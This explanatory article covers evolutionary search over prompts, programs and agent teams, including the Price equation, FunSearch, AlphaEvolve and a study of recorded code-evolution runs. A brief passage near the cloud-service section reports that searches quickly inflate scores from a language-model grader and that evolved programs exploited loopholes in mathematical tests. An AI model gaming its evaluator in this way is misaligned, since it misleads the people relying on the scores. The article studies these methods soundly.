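# Evolutionary selection over code, prompts and configurations in AI systems

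## What evolutionary selection means for the parts of an AI system

In evolutionary selection, a search program improves a part of an AI system by producing many versions of it, scoring each one, discarding the poor ones and building the next versions from the good ones. The part may be a computer program, a prompt (the written instructions that a language model receives before a task), a set of training settings, or the whole codebase of an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps). Computer scientists have evolved programs and settings this way for decades, but using language models to write the new versions is newer. *CoEvolve* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, traces the recent work from EvoPrompt (2024), which evolved prompts, and FunSearch (2024), which discovered programs, to AlphaEvolve (2025), which improves algorithms by editing their code.

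As in biology, selection can act on the parts of an AI system and on the whole system at the same time, and it may favour different variants at each level. An instruction might spread from prompt to prompt while making every agent that carries it slightly worse. People still mostly choose the test and control the copying, as breeders do (the alternative, an ecosystem in which they do neither, is disputed). Even with that control, they can reward the wrong thing at the wrong scale.

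### A loop over four prompts

Suppose a company wants a language model to extract the delivery date from customers' emails. It has twenty emails with known answers and four candidate prompts. An evolutionary search runs all four prompts on the emails, keeps the two that get the most dates right, and has a language model reword each of those once.

| Prompt | Correct out of 20 | Outcome | Score of its reworded child |
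|---|---|---|---|
| "Find the date." | 9 | discarded | – |
| "Read the email twice, then give the delivery date." | 12 | discarded | – |
| "Give the delivery date as day, month and year." | 14 | kept | 13 |
| "List every date, then pick the day the goods arrive." | 16 | kept | 17 |

The average rose from 12.75 in the first round to 15 in the second, which has two survivors and two children. Each prompt is a variant, the twenty emails with their answers are the evaluator, and the rewording model is the mutation operator, the procedure that turns a parent into a changed child. A lineage is a variant together with its ancestors or its descendants.

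*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's scheme to three principles, all of which this loop satisfies. Individuals differ from one another, the differences affect how many descendants they leave, and success is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Without variation, the search would have four identical prompts and nothing to choose between. If it kept two prompts at random, scores would drift. If the model wrote every new prompt without seeing a survivor, the success of the old prompts would have no effect on the new ones. Noise in the test also weakens inheritance, because a gap of one email in twenty may be due to luck, which offspring do not inherit.

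Lewontin's principles do not specify how traits are inherited. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, so the principles also apply to text files. Nor do they require scarcity. Two bacterial strains in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster. However, the three principles are a summary and can mislead. If the rewording model had replaced both survivors with children that scored 2.25 points less than their parents, the average score would have stayed at 12.75, even though variants differed, the better ones left more descendants and good parents had relatively good children. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) proposed two new formulations to replace the usual one, arguing that such summaries serve two different purposes.

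### Which parts a search can copy

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides the changeable parts of an agent into the model, its context (prompt and memory), its tools, and its architecture, which may cover one agent or several. Selection copies and scores these parts, so it helps to know what a copy of each part consists of and what has to run before the part can be scored.

| Part | What copying it means | What earns the score |
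|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | duplicating the file of trained numbers, or only the starting values | the trained model |
| Settings (learning rate, thresholds and the like) | giving another run the same values | the run that uses them |
| Prompts | duplicating the text, usually with some rewording | the agent that follows it |
| Tools and memory | duplicating a function's code, or a store of notes | the agent that calls or reads it |
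| Programs | duplicating the source code | the program as it executes |
| Whole agents | duplicating the harness: the code, prompts, tools and memory around the language model | the agent on a set of tasks |
| Teams | duplicating the roles, the prompts and the order in which members pass on work | the team's joint result |

Weights complicate selection because training changes them after a model is created and before it is tested. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) distinguishes heritable learning, where the next generation receives the trained weights, from nonheritable learning, where it receives only the initial values. Copying trained weights passes on a solution to the current problem, whereas copying initial values favours models that learn well. The second approach can work even though the search discards what each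 model learned in training.

Frank illustrates the point with a simplified version of an old simulation by Hinton and Nowlan. Each individual is a string of twenty bits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings counts as a success. All the others score the same, so selection alone has no gradient to follow. If each individual flips its bits at random for several rounds before the scoring, strings that begin close to the target hit it more often and leave more copies of the original, unflipped string. The population can then move towards the target step by step. The designer of an agent with a memory has the same choice about whether copies of the agent include the notes it made on the job.

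Prompts and programs are easier to evolve because they are text. Teams of agents are also largely text, since in many multi-agent systems the prompts define both the roles and the tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes recent methods that search over these prompt-encoded configurations. One of them, AutoAgents, optimises the roles and execution plan of an entire team. Other projects, listed in *CoEvolve*, work on a single component: MemEvolve on the architecture of an agent's memory, EvolveMem on its retrieval settings, and Meta-Team on the organisation of the team. A component that did well in one system may fit poorly once the rest of the system changes. According to *CoEvolve*, for example, work on single components can change how agents collaborate without changing the memories that the collaboration relies on.

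In these papers, the word "evolve" covers much that is not selection. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, counts as evolution both repeatedly refining an agent's prompt and using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve its weights. In one of its examples, Multi-Agent Evolve, a single model acts as proposer, solver and judge and trains on the results. The model changes, but no rival versions of it compete to be copied. Frank would see less difference between this and selection, because in his mathematics a population that narrows to a single set of parameters changes by the same rule as ordinary gradient training, which adjusts the weights in whichever direction improves performance. That connection is real, but it does not help much in determining whether a part can spread at the expense of its neighbours, because such spread requires rivals.

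### Replicators and interactors

A prompt does nothing until a model runs it. The search copies the prompt's text, but the score measures how well an agent handles these twenty emails using that text, a particular model and particular tools. The same text may score differently with another model.

Philosophers of biology call the two roles "replicator" and "interactor". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) traces them to Richard Dawkins, who generalised the gene into the "replicator" in the 1970s, and to David Hull, who split Dawkins's notion in two in 1980. In Hull's account, a replicator "passes on its structure directly in replication". An interactor meets its environment "as a cohesive whole", and this causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. When predators chase a herd of deer, the deer are interactors and the genes that make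 some of them swift are replicators. In the email example, the agent is the interactor and the prompt is the replicator.

One entity can be both a replicator and an interactor. In *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning*, a paper on root fungi, Katula, Johnson and colleagues (2026) stress that it need not be. They mention transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around a genome, as a case where one entity may be both, with varying consequences for the host. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, hold that interactors are the causal units of selection and replicators are not. On that view, someone who wants to know why a prompt spread should look first at what the agent did in the test.

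How much text counts as one replicator depends on how the search copies it. Geneticists have long argued over the same question about chromosomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that neighbouring genes that are nearly always inherited together cannot count as separate replicators, because they do not behave as separate units in reproduction. The same is true of sentences in a search that only copies whole prompts, so a useless sentence spreads along with a good one beside it. If the search uses crossover, which combines material from two parents, a sentence can be separated from its neighbours and spread or disappear independently of them.

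Language models also make the concept of copying harder to apply, since a rewritten prompt may share hardly a phrase with its parent. Biologists had a similar difficulty with inheritance outside the genes, and some prefer the broader concept of a "reproducer", which does not require high fidelity. Godfrey-Smith's version requires only knowing "who came from whom, and roughly where one begins and another ends", as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and a search log normally records this.

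### Units, levels and conflict between them

A unit of selection is whatever a search keeps or discards, and copies as a whole, because of its score. A level of selection is the scale at which differences in success decide what gets copied. In *The Levels of Selection*, Brandon argued that biologists had treated two separable questions as one under the name "unit of selection". The two questions can have different answers in AI systems too.

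Take a team of four agents. If the search scores only the joint result, and copies all four prompts or none, then the team is the unit and selection acts at the level of teams. Suppose it also gives each agent a mark of its own and copies the prompts with high marks into the next round. Now agents compete within the team while teams compete with one another, an arrangement known as nested selection. (Selection can also reach the mutation operator indirectly, through the success of the variants it writes; this is second-order selection.)

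Biology has clear cases in which selection at one level opposes selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus* that affects particles in the cell's fluid. Inside a cell, the mutant particles suppress the normal ones and multiply, but an organism with only mutant particles dies, so both kinds persist. Katula and colleagues cite a study of the wildflower *Impatiens capensis* in which selection between individuals favoured large plants, which take more resources, while groups of smaller plants did better.

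When Lewontin wrote, there was a great deal of theory about selection at levels other than the individual, but almost no direct tests. The Stanford entry now cites laboratory, field and breeding experiments in which selection between groups proved extremely effective. In *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson gives a rule with occasional exceptions: adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. For a team of agents, this would mean that good teamwork requires scoring the team, and that scoring agents individually puts teamwork at risk, though how much risk varies from case to case.

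### The Price equation for two levels

The geneticist George Price published an equation in the early 1970s that separates the two contributions. For teams of equal size it reads:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W_k, Z_k) + E(W_k ΔZ_k)

Suppose the quantity of interest is the share of "selfish" parts, in the biologist's sense of parts that out-copy their teammates and lower the output of the team. One might be a prompt that makes its agent spend most of a shared computing budget on its own subtask. The symbols then mean the following:

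- k is a label that runs over the teams.
- Z_k is the share of selfish parts in team k, and z̄ is their share in the whole population.
- W_k is the average number of copies that a part of team k leaves in the next round, and w̄ is the same average over all parts.
- ΔZ_k is the selfish share among the descendants of team k, minus Z_k. Δz̄ is the corresponding change in the whole population.
- E is the average over teams.
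- Cov is the covariance over teams: for each team, multiply the amount by which W_k exceeds its mean by the amount by which Z_k exceeds its mean, then average the products.

The derivation takes one step, which Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, sets out for groups or any other labelled things. Let q_k be team k's share of all parts at the start, and q′_k the share of all descendants that come from team k, so that q′_k = q_k W_k / w̄. Write Z′_k for the new selfish share, Z_k + ΔZ_k. Adding and subtracting the same sum gives

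Δz̄ = Σ q′_k Z′_k − Σ q_k Z_k = Σ (q′_k − q_k) Z_k + Σ q′_k ΔZ_k.

The first sum is the change caused by some teams leaving more descendants than others. The second is the change inside the teams. Multiplying both sums by w̄ gives the covariance and the average above.

Now take two invented teams of four parts each. Team A has one selfish part and team B has three.

| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
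|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish parts at the start | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Copies left by each selfish part | 4 | 2 | |
| Copies left by each other part | 3 | 1 | |
| Selfish parts in the next round | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | 6 of 7 (85.7%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Average copies per part | 3.25 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Selfish parts out-copy their neighbours in both teams, so their share rises within each team, but their share of the whole population does not change. For the between-team term, team A is 0.75 above the mean number of copies and 0.25 below the mean selfish share, while team B is 0.75 below and 0.25 above. Each product is −0.1875, and so is their average. The within-team term multiplies each team's mean number of copies by the rise in its selfish share, which gives 3.25 × 0.0577 for A and 1.75 × 0.1071 for B. Both come to +0.1875. The two terms sum to zero because team A's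 greater output exactly offsets the advantage of selfish parts within each team.

If the search instead copies only whole teams, each copy has the same selfish share as its original, so ΔZ_k is zero for both teams and the within-team term is zero, leaving only the between-team term. With the same team averages as before, Δz̄ is −0.1875 / 2.5 = −0.075, and the selfish share drops from 50% to 42.5% in one round. It would keep falling towards 25%, the share in team A, but no lower, because copying whole teams cannot produce a team with a smaller share. That would take a mutation that removes team A's one selfish part.

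The same equation applies to the email example, with single prompts replacing teams and scores replacing selfish shares. Each of the two survivors leaves two descendants, counting itself, and the covariance term is 2.25, which is the entire gain. The second term is zero because one rewording gained a point and the other lost one. Frank stresses that this term includes everything other than selection. When the mutation operator is a language model that reads the failed emails before rewriting the prompt, the second term may be large and positive, and part of the improvement will then come from the rewriting, not from the choice of survivors.

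### What the equation leaves open

The equation holds for any two populations connected by descent, whatever produced the change between them. Frank called it a "mathematical tautology", a phrase that critics of the equation later used against it. It can't predict what happens to teams A and B after the first round without an added rule for how many copies a part leaves as its team's composition changes. One rule that fits the figures is that a part leaves 4 − 4Z_k copies, plus one more if it is selfish. Under that rule, with the teams kept separate, the perfect balance of the first round doesn't last. The selfish share dips to 49% in the second round, is back at 50.8% after the third, and then climbs as selfish parts become more common in team A.

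Causes are harder to identify, because the between-group term can be nonzero even when nobody would say that selection is acting between groups. Okasha and Otsuka (2020) show this in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. A herd of fast deer, for example, does better than a herd of slow deer simply because fast deer do better individually. The same thing happens with AI parts. Suppose a fast part leaves two copies and a slow part leaves one, whichever team it is in. If team A has one fast part out of four and team B has three out of four, the between-team term is +0.0625, even though a part's team has no effect on how many copies it leaves.

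An alternative called contextual analysis handles this case better. It fits a regression in which a part's success depends on its own character and, separately, on the make-up of its team. For the fast and slow parts, it correctly assigns +0.25 to the parts and nothing to the teams. For the selfish parts, it gives +0.25 and −0.25, where the Price equation gave +0.1875 and −0.1875. Both pairs add up to zero, so the total doesn't show which split is right. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Okasha concluded that neither method correctly separates the causes in every case, though contextual analysis may be better for most cases of selection at several levels. *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (Glymour, 2026) objects that Okasha and Otsuka set hidden common causes aside for simplicity, and proposes reading causes from the partial derivatives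 of the equation's right-hand side instead.

The designer of an AI search has an advantage over a field biologist because she can move a part unchanged from team A to team B and run the test again. A fast part would again leave two copies. A selfish part would leave fewer than the four it left in team A, and the size of the drop would directly measure the team's effect.

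## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published online in December 2023, set the pattern for evolving programs with a language model. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) describes how FunSearch pairs a model that writes programs with an evaluator that runs them. The evaluator rejects programs that crash, run too long or give invalid output, and scores the rest. The scored programs go into a database, which FunSearch draws on to build the next prompts.

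FunSearch's main test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three positions along each of n axes such that no three points lie on a line (lines wrap around the edges). A fixed, human-written skeleton starts from an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not form a line with two points already in the set. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that treated all points alike. With eight axes, where the grid has 6,561 points, it found a set of 512 points, and the previous record was 496.

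Each prompt contained two earlier functions, ordered by score and labelled versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of version 2, which the model had to complete. The search used about a million completions from a fast model whose weights never changed.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, extends the method to larger programs and stronger models. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the differences:

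| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test one program | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many machines |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from larger models | none | yes |
| Scores | one | one or several |

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

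The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be crude as long as it runs. Special comments in the code mark the start and end of each block that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest of the code stays fixed. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier, and the user marks the network definition and the list of training settings but not the scoring function.

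At the start of each cycle, the database supplies a parent program to edit and several "inspirations", which are earlier programs included for reference. The prompt contains these programs and their scores, along with the user's instructions and any background material, such as a research paper. In the illustration, the parent labels 86.2% of images correctly and an inspiration labels 79.6%. Because the prompt includes both, the model can carry an idea from one lineage into another, which is a loose form of crossover.

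In AlphaEvolve, the language model outputs a list of replacements, each giving the exact lines to remove and the lines to insert in their place. In one example, it edits a classifier by increasing the number of network blocks from three to six and switching to a training method that penalises large weights. At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many proposals quickly, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones.

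AlphaEvolve applies the replacements and sends the child to the evaluator. A full test may take around 100 hours of computing, so users can arrange tests in stages of increasing difficulty, and a child moves on only if it does well enough at each one. If the full test takes an hour and a one-minute test lets through 15 children out of 100, testing the whole batch takes under 17 hours instead of 100. However, the search loses any child that does badly on small cases but well on large ones.

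Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* describes three stages of evaluation for the version that Google now sells: checking the code without running it, testing whether it works correctly, and measuring its performance. Google's advice on incorrect programs is not quite consistent. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* makes correctness a strict requirement, so an incorrect program fails however fast it is. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four tests out of five gets 0.8 and can still become a parent. A user can largely combine the two approaches by giving partial credit but making the penalty for each failed test larger than any possible gain in speed, so that a program never outscores a more correct one by being faster.

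Finally, the child enters the database with its scores and outputs and may serve as a parent or an inspiration in later cycles. Many cycles run at the same time, so the population has no clear generations.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

If the database always supplied its top-scoring program as the parent, the whole population would soon descend from one program. The search would then stall once small edits to that program stopped helping. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database draws on two older methods, islands and an algorithm called MAP-Elites, although Novikov and colleagues do not explain how it combines them.

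Islands are subpopulations that evolve separately. FunSearch draws both programs in a prompt from the same island, favouring shorter and higher-scoring ones. Periodically, it ranks the islands by their best program, empties the worse half, and restarts each emptied island from a copy of one of the surviving islands' best programs. Suppose the best scores on four islands are 20, 18, 15 and 12. FunSearch deletes every program on the third and fourth islands, including one on the third that scored 14, but keeps a program on the first that scored 5.

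This resembles selection between groups, because a program's survival depends partly on the other programs on its island. But FunSearch starts each new population from a single program rather than copying a whole island. A program's score also doesn't depend on its neighbours, so it cannot gain by harming them, unlike the selfish parts in the Price equation example.

MAP-Elites sorts programs into kinds and keeps the best of each. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on speeding up encryption software, mentions program length and code complexity as features for sorting them. In an invented example, four programs plan routes through a warehouse. Each program's score is the percentage by which it cuts walking distance, and programs of up to 40 lines count as short.

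| Program | Length | Distance saved | If the search keeps the top two | If it keeps the best of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 lines | 6% | discarded | kept |
| B | 30 lines | 4% | discarded | discarded |
| C | 90 lines | 9% | kept | kept |
| D | 120 lines | 8% | kept | discarded |

Under MAP-Elites, program A survives and D does not, even though D saves more, because A only has to beat B while D has to beat C. Suppose C and D use the same method, and no small edit takes either of them past 9.5%. A uses a different method, and one edit turns it into a 35-line program that saves 10%. A search that kept the top two programs would have discarded A before the model could make that edit.

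In the cloud service, the kinds correspond to the user's metrics. If the evaluator returns accuracy and speed, the database keeps the best program on each, as well as the Pareto frontier, the programs that no other program matches on every metric and beats on at least one. Google Cloud advises users to keep to three to five metrics, because with more, almost every program is on the frontier and the search becomes unfocused.

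### Results and their baselines

Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they either worked only in arithmetic with the two values 0 and 1 or could not be applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix. Because AlphaEvolve's method can be applied repeatedly, its saving over Strassen's compounds, reaching about 12% for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, which split into 4×4 blocks six times over.

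AlphaEvolve evolved a search procedure for finding ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Each version's score combined the smallest number of multiplications it reached with the share of random starts that reached that number. Starting from a standard procedure, AlphaEvolve made 15 successive mutations to the optimiser, the starting values, the error measure and the settings. It improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes but only equalled the records for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

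In Google's data centres, the baseline was the rule already in use for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors sit idle wastes them, and the rule has to avoid this. If a job would take a fraction c of a machine's free processing capacity and a fraction m of its free memory, the evolved rule gives that machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and, among other considerations, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine on which the job takes 20% of both scores −2.4. One on which it takes 10% of the processing capacity and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, so the rule favours machines where the two run down together.

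AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator on past workloads, and engineers checked the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After they deployed it, measurements across Google's machines showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. These measurements are stronger evidence than a benchmark score because they come from the rule in use. The rule had been running for more than a year when Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system.

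The second engineering result concerns a kernel, or low-level routine, that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for dividing large multiplications into pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule written by Google's experts, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Engineers kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search to check that the rule worked on other shapes. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

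On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some of the improvements were small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it fitted 593 spheres around a central sphere of the same size; the previous record was 592.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) extended this to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and also described the failures. The system rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. They mainly used what they call search mode, in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program receives the best object found so far and a time limit, such as 100 seconds, and is scored on the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language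 model can therefore produce a program that runs millions of fast trials.

In search mode, a program passes on its code and also an improved object, which its successors use as their starting point. Programs that make large, rough improvements do well early in a run, while those that polish do better later. The same program could therefore succeed at the start and fail at the end under the same evaluator.

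Hints from researchers greatly affected AlphaEvolve's results. One problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible. This is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could remove on the order of q log q points from a grid of q² points. After the researchers told it that removing about q^1.5 points was possible, it soon found constructions of that order. The hint changed the variants that the model proposed but not the test.

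Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve was best at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had time to work out. They thought human experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements, and that it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed deep new ideas.

### What the evolutionary part adds

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve to test whether a strong language model could find good programs without selection. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, with three runs for each setting. In the "no evolution" version, the model received the same initial program every time, so it could make many proposals but could not build on earlier ones.

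That version did clearly worse on both tasks. It can only find programs one edit away from the starting program, whereas the improved matrix search took 15 mutations. Every child has the same parent, so in terms of the Price equation, there are no differences between parents for selection to act on.

AlphaEvolve also produced worse results without the background material in the prompt, with only a small model, or when it could change only the error measure instead of the whole file. Results also fell without "meta prompts", instructions that the language model writes for itself and that evolve in a separate database.

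These comparisons show that building on earlier programs helps. They provide less evidence about how to choose the parent programs, because no version still built on earlier programs but picked parents at random or removed islands and MAP-Elites. Part of the gain may come simply from showing the model its earlier attempts and their scores.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheap one as sources of variation on one problem. The cheap model cost about a fifteenth as much per word read and a thirtieth as much per word written. It needed about twice as many calls to beat the published record, but still did so for much less money, a few dollars in total. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model's different, usually poorer ideas added variety. But on Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found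 the most elaborate constructions.

### AlphaEvolve as a cloud service

By 2026, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly. Google DeepMind's one-year update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that engineers used it in designing the company's next generation of AI chips and that it cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google opened a private preview for cloud customers in December 2025 and released the system to all of them on 9 July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026).

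In AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud, Google runs the language models and the database and assembles the prompts. The customer writes the evaluator, runs it on its own machines and sends back the scores. One experiment can have between 2 and 100,000 programs, with a default of 100, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. Since 26 October 2026, new experiments have used Gemini 4 Argon unless the customer chooses another model.

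The payments company Klarna reported doubling the speed of a large training pipeline after exploring nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. FM Logistic, a warehouse operator, reported a 10.4% improvement on routes it had already optimised heavily. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that all such figures come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks. It also quotes a practitioner who credits most of the published results to well-designed test environments. This view is consistent with the effect of expert advice in the mathematical study.

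Google Cloud's *Prohibited use cases and restrictions* forbids use for bypassing encryption or authentication, or for malicious security research, such as generating scripts that exploit software flaws. Google enforces its policies with safety filters that can silently drop a candidate before it reaches the customer, so some selection happens outside the customer's evaluator. Google warns that sensitive wording in a problem description or an error log can trigger these filters.

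Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* rules out using the system to write a program from a plain-language description or to tidy up code style. It also advises against using it for linear programming and similar problems, for which exact methods exist and will probably do better. Tasks that need a person to judge every candidate are also unsuitable. The suggested workaround is to have an expert repeatedly choose the better of two outputs, fit a statistical model to those choices, and use that model as the evaluator. Google advises against having a language model score candidates during the search, because the search quickly finds ways to inflate the score. Georgiev and colleagues saw programs exploit loopholes even in mathematical tests.

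### ShinkaEvolve and EvoX

ShinkaEvolve (2025), an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to find good programs with fewer evaluations by changing two steps of the cycle. When it samples parents, it favors programs with high scores and few existing children, so one early success cannot take over the search. It also rejects new programs that are too similar to existing ones before evaluating them. This novelty check acts earlier than MAP-Elites, which maintains variety among the programs that the search stores.

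EvoX (2026) evolves its search strategy along with its programs. AlphaEvolve's designers fix the rules for choosing and varying programs in advance, while EvoX revises these rules during the run according to how much progress the programs make under them. This is second-order selection, since a rule lasts only if it leads to good programs. AlphaEvolve's evolving meta prompts are a narrower case, because they change the instructions to the model but not how parents are chosen.

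It is hard to say which design is best. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open-source system and compares it with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on nine problems under equal budgets. CodeEvolve did best on six. It also equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, but the budgets in that comparison were not matched. CodeEvolve's own developers ran both comparisons.

### Whole programs under a fixed test

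FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select whole programs. Even when the model edits only one line, the system scores and stores the complete program and reuses it in later prompts. Useless lines can therefore spread, as useless sentences do when a search copies whole prompts. FunSearch's preference for shorter programs partly counters this, and a simplicity metric in AlphaEvolve can too. Studies of recorded searches, such as *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), examine how much of the code in a successful lineage contributes to its score.

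The evaluator scores whole programs, so the search cannot reward a line that makes its program worse. For parts of a program to spread at the expense of the whole, they would need a second way to spread. The inspirations come close to providing one, because the model might repeatedly borrow a striking but useless idea from them. Even then, each program that used the idea would have to pass the same evaluator, which the search cannot edit.

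The language model, which acts as the mutation operator, does not evolve during a run. FunSearch's model was frozen, and Google's cloud service stores the choice of model with each experiment, so a new default does not affect existing experiments. The model can change substantially between runs. An experiment set up with the default model at the start of September 2026 would use Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the same experiment set up again in November would use Gemini 4 Argon. Any improvement from that change would not result from selection among the customer's programs.

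## What changes during a search over code

A search over code is usually reported only by the score of its best program. A high score may come from a new algorithm, better settings for an old one, or code that happens to suit the test cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* examines the full records of 121 runs, not just their best scores. These records form a dataset called EvoTrace and contain every program along with its parent, its score and the prompt that produced it.

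The runs used four frameworks: OpenEvolve (an open-source version of AlphaEvolve), ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which is best known for evolving prompts. Five language models wrote the edits, and each run lasted 100 iterations. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square. The other ten were C++ problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site.

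### Common edits and useful edits

The researchers read samples of the edits and sorted them into nine kinds. A language model then labelled every edit in the dataset, giving most of them more than one label. To check the labels, one researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of these edits.

Tuning, which changes numerical constants, was the most common kind of edit, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an external software library as for other edits. For example, if one in five other edits helped, nearly one in two library edits would. The odds ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the same computation more efficient and 1.55 for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm.

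The figure for libraries is the least reliable of the three, because it rests on 104 edits and this was the only label on which the model and the researcher agreed poorly. Library edits also tend to introduce a new method. In one run, a single edit imported two optimisation libraries and added a new optimiser. Tuning also seemed useful, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

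The median winning program was six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. A typical run produced roughly 100 programs, so over 90 of them were not ancestors of the winner, though some may have influenced it by appearing in prompts as examples.

### Deleted lines that return

In one run, a program set a "cooling rate" to 0.99992, and its child changed the value to 0.99988. A few iterations later, a descendant restored the original line exactly, a reversal that geneticists call a back mutation. The lineage then deleted and restored the line again.

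In the median run, about 30% of added lines restored something the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations earlier. The share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. According to the paper's appendix, the count includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of code restored exactly must be lower. The main text nevertheless describes all these lines as exact copies.

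Some of the repetition comes from the edit format a framework uses. On one contest problem, lines that differed from old ones only in their numbers made up 20% of the changed code when a model wrote small patches, but only 2% when the same model rewrote the whole program. Restoring a line can also be useful, because an old constant may suit the new code around it. Still, a search that does not show the model what the lineage has already deleted will sometimes test the same idea twice.

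The same waste occurs between runs, since a new search normally starts with no record of earlier ones. *EvoMem* (Volkov, Khrulkov and colleagues, 2026) stored promising ideas after each run and supplied relevant ones to later searches. On average, this improved the search's results or speed in most of the settings tested, though the benefit varied by task.

### Replaying a breakthrough

EvoReplay, the software that accompanies the dataset, can return to a point in an old run and repeat it. The researchers chose 36 moments at which a run had produced a new best program and sent each saved prompt to a model ten more times. Nearly all the replies were working programs, but they almost never matched the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

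*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* concludes that the gain is broadly reproducible but the program is not. However, the 76% is a share of the breakthrough child's whole score, not of its gain over the parent. If the parent scored 80 and the child 100, a replay that reached 76% of the child's score would be worse than the parent. The figure does show that a breakthrough is one of a wide range of programs that the same prompt could have produced.

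Offspring can inherit this kind of luck, unlike luck in the test, because the program gets the same score every time an exact test runs it.

### How much of the gain is tuning

To separate tuning from changes of structure, the researchers treated a program as a structure s containing adjustable constants θ. They then held the structure fixed and searched for better constants. The tuning gap is

Δ(s) = f_evo − f_tuned(s),

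where f_evo is the best score of the whole evolutionary run and f_tuned(s) is the best score that tuning reaches with structure s. A large positive gap means that the run found something that tuning this program could not supply. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning this one program would have done at least as well as the entire run.

A language model chose up to eight constants in a program taken from partway through a run and proposed a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try, then had 24 tests to find better values. This improved 22 of 36 programs, left eight unchanged and made six worse. The researchers compared 15 of the programs with the final best program from the same run, and 13 matched or beat it after tuning.

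The largest gain was on a Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. The evolutionary run finished at 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

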